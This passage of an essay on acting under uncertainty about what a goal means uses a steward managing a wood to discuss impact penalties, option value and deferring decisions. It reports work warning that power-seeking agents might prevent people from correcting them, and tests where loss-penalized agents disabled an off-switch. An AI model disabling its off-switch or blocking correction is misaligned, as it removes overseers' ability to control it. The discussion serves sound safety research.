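The steward could also use the candidate ontologies' own utility functions as the auxiliary goals, and penalize each act for the losses L_A and L_B. This brings back the problem of units. Random goals share a scale because the designers draw every reward from between 0 and 1. Multiplying all the goals' rewards by the same number doesn't change the penalty in attainable utility preservation, but multiplying one goal's rewards by 1,000 makes that goal dominate both sums in the formula. If the steward divides each loss by the range of values under that ontology, cutting loses nothing under A and the whole range under B, while thinning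 loses a twentieth of the range under A and nothing under B. Using the candidates' utility functions protects every ontology on the list, but not any that the steward has left out.

### Options for the agent and options for everyone else

A steward who wanted to be ready for any instruction might buy the neighbouring woods, stockpile machinery and prevent the landowner from hiring anyone else. Turner and colleagues warned in 2022 that an agent sharing a world with people should not always maximize its own ability to achieve goals, because doing so might lead it to prevent them from correcting it. The option value in their formula is the agent's own, and an agent can gain options by taking them away from other people.

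Penalizing gains in ability is a partial remedy. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues that used the never-acted baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled an off-switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. But penalizing gains also discourages useful improvements, such as planting a second wood.

*SIGMA* (2026) includes written principles for language models that address this problem. Under these principles, a model should avoid acquiring capabilities or influence beyond what its task requires, even if a user offers more. It should also accept a worse expected outcome in return for less risk of irreversible harm. This goes beyond Arrow and Fisher, whose planner waits only when waiting has the higher expected value. The principles rest on the assumption that missed opportunities usually recur, which is a reasonable default for many tasks. But in a wood where untended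 stems attract deadly beetles, the chance to thin the trees may not return. Krakovna and colleagues give the similar example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash.

### Questions that evidence will not settle

Waiting has no option value when no evidence could change the credences. Once the steward knows that the roots are joined, no survey can change the credences in B and C, so the expected loss from felling 39 of the 40 stems stays the same however long the steward waits. E[max], the expected value of choosing after waiting, therefore equals max E, the expected value of the best choice now.

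Further thinking can change the steward's mind even when no observation would. The landowner might decide what they care about, or a philosopher might find a better argument about what counts as one tree. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai discusses an extreme case where a future civilization tries to influence universes much larger than its own, perhaps because one of them is running ours as a simulation. Dai notes that many of the questions involved, such as how to value strange processes and entities in other universes, are philosophical and seem to allow no empirical feedback. A mistake at any step could waste an enormous amount of value.

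Dai concludes that people should preserve and improve their collective competence in philosophy before anyone has to act. He wants AI systems whose philosophical ability grows along with their other abilities, so that they can help correct their users' errors instead of merely deferring to them. One objection is that this resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising a vast reward with a tiny probability. The analogy doesn't seem close to Dai, because he recommends getting into a position to work out what to do, rather than paying the stranger.

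### Leaving the choice of rule for later

An agent can also postpone the choice between averaging, bargaining and the other rules. In the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Paul Christiano suggested negotiating only a little now, for instance by giving each of two theories half of the resources, and leaving most of the bargaining between value systems to the future. He compared this to an organization run by five people with different values. People should try to keep the option of combining their theories later, when they better understand how to do it. They should therefore judge a rule more by how well it works in the interim than by its elegance.

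Learning can make the choice of rule unnecessary. If a steward knows both that the roots are joined and that the landowner meant the organism, only one candidate remains and the steward doesn't need k. If the steward is still undecided between B and C, a rule will eventually be needed, and waiting helps only if later reasoning about rules is better.

The interim arrangement must also preserve what is still to be decided. Giving A half of the wood to cut would defeat the purpose if the cutting starved a root that ran under both halves. A better rule for the steward would forbid any act that loses more than, say, a tenth of the range of values under any serious candidate. This rule permits thinning and forbids cutting, and it doesn't require a value for k. However, if the list of candidates is long enough, it can forbid everything, including waiting.

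Whoever decides later may also decide badly. Suppose the steward leaves the wood to a successor who will know everything about the roots and the instruction, but who will choose wrongly between cutting and thinning with probability q. The wrong choice is worth 0.8 if stems are what matters and 0 if the organism is, for an average of 0.64. Leaving the decision to the successor then scores 1 − 0.36q, which beats thinning now as long as q is below about 0.44. If q is instead the probability that the successor will sell the wood to someone who destroys it, leaving the decision scores 1 − q, and the steward should thin now if q is above 0.16.
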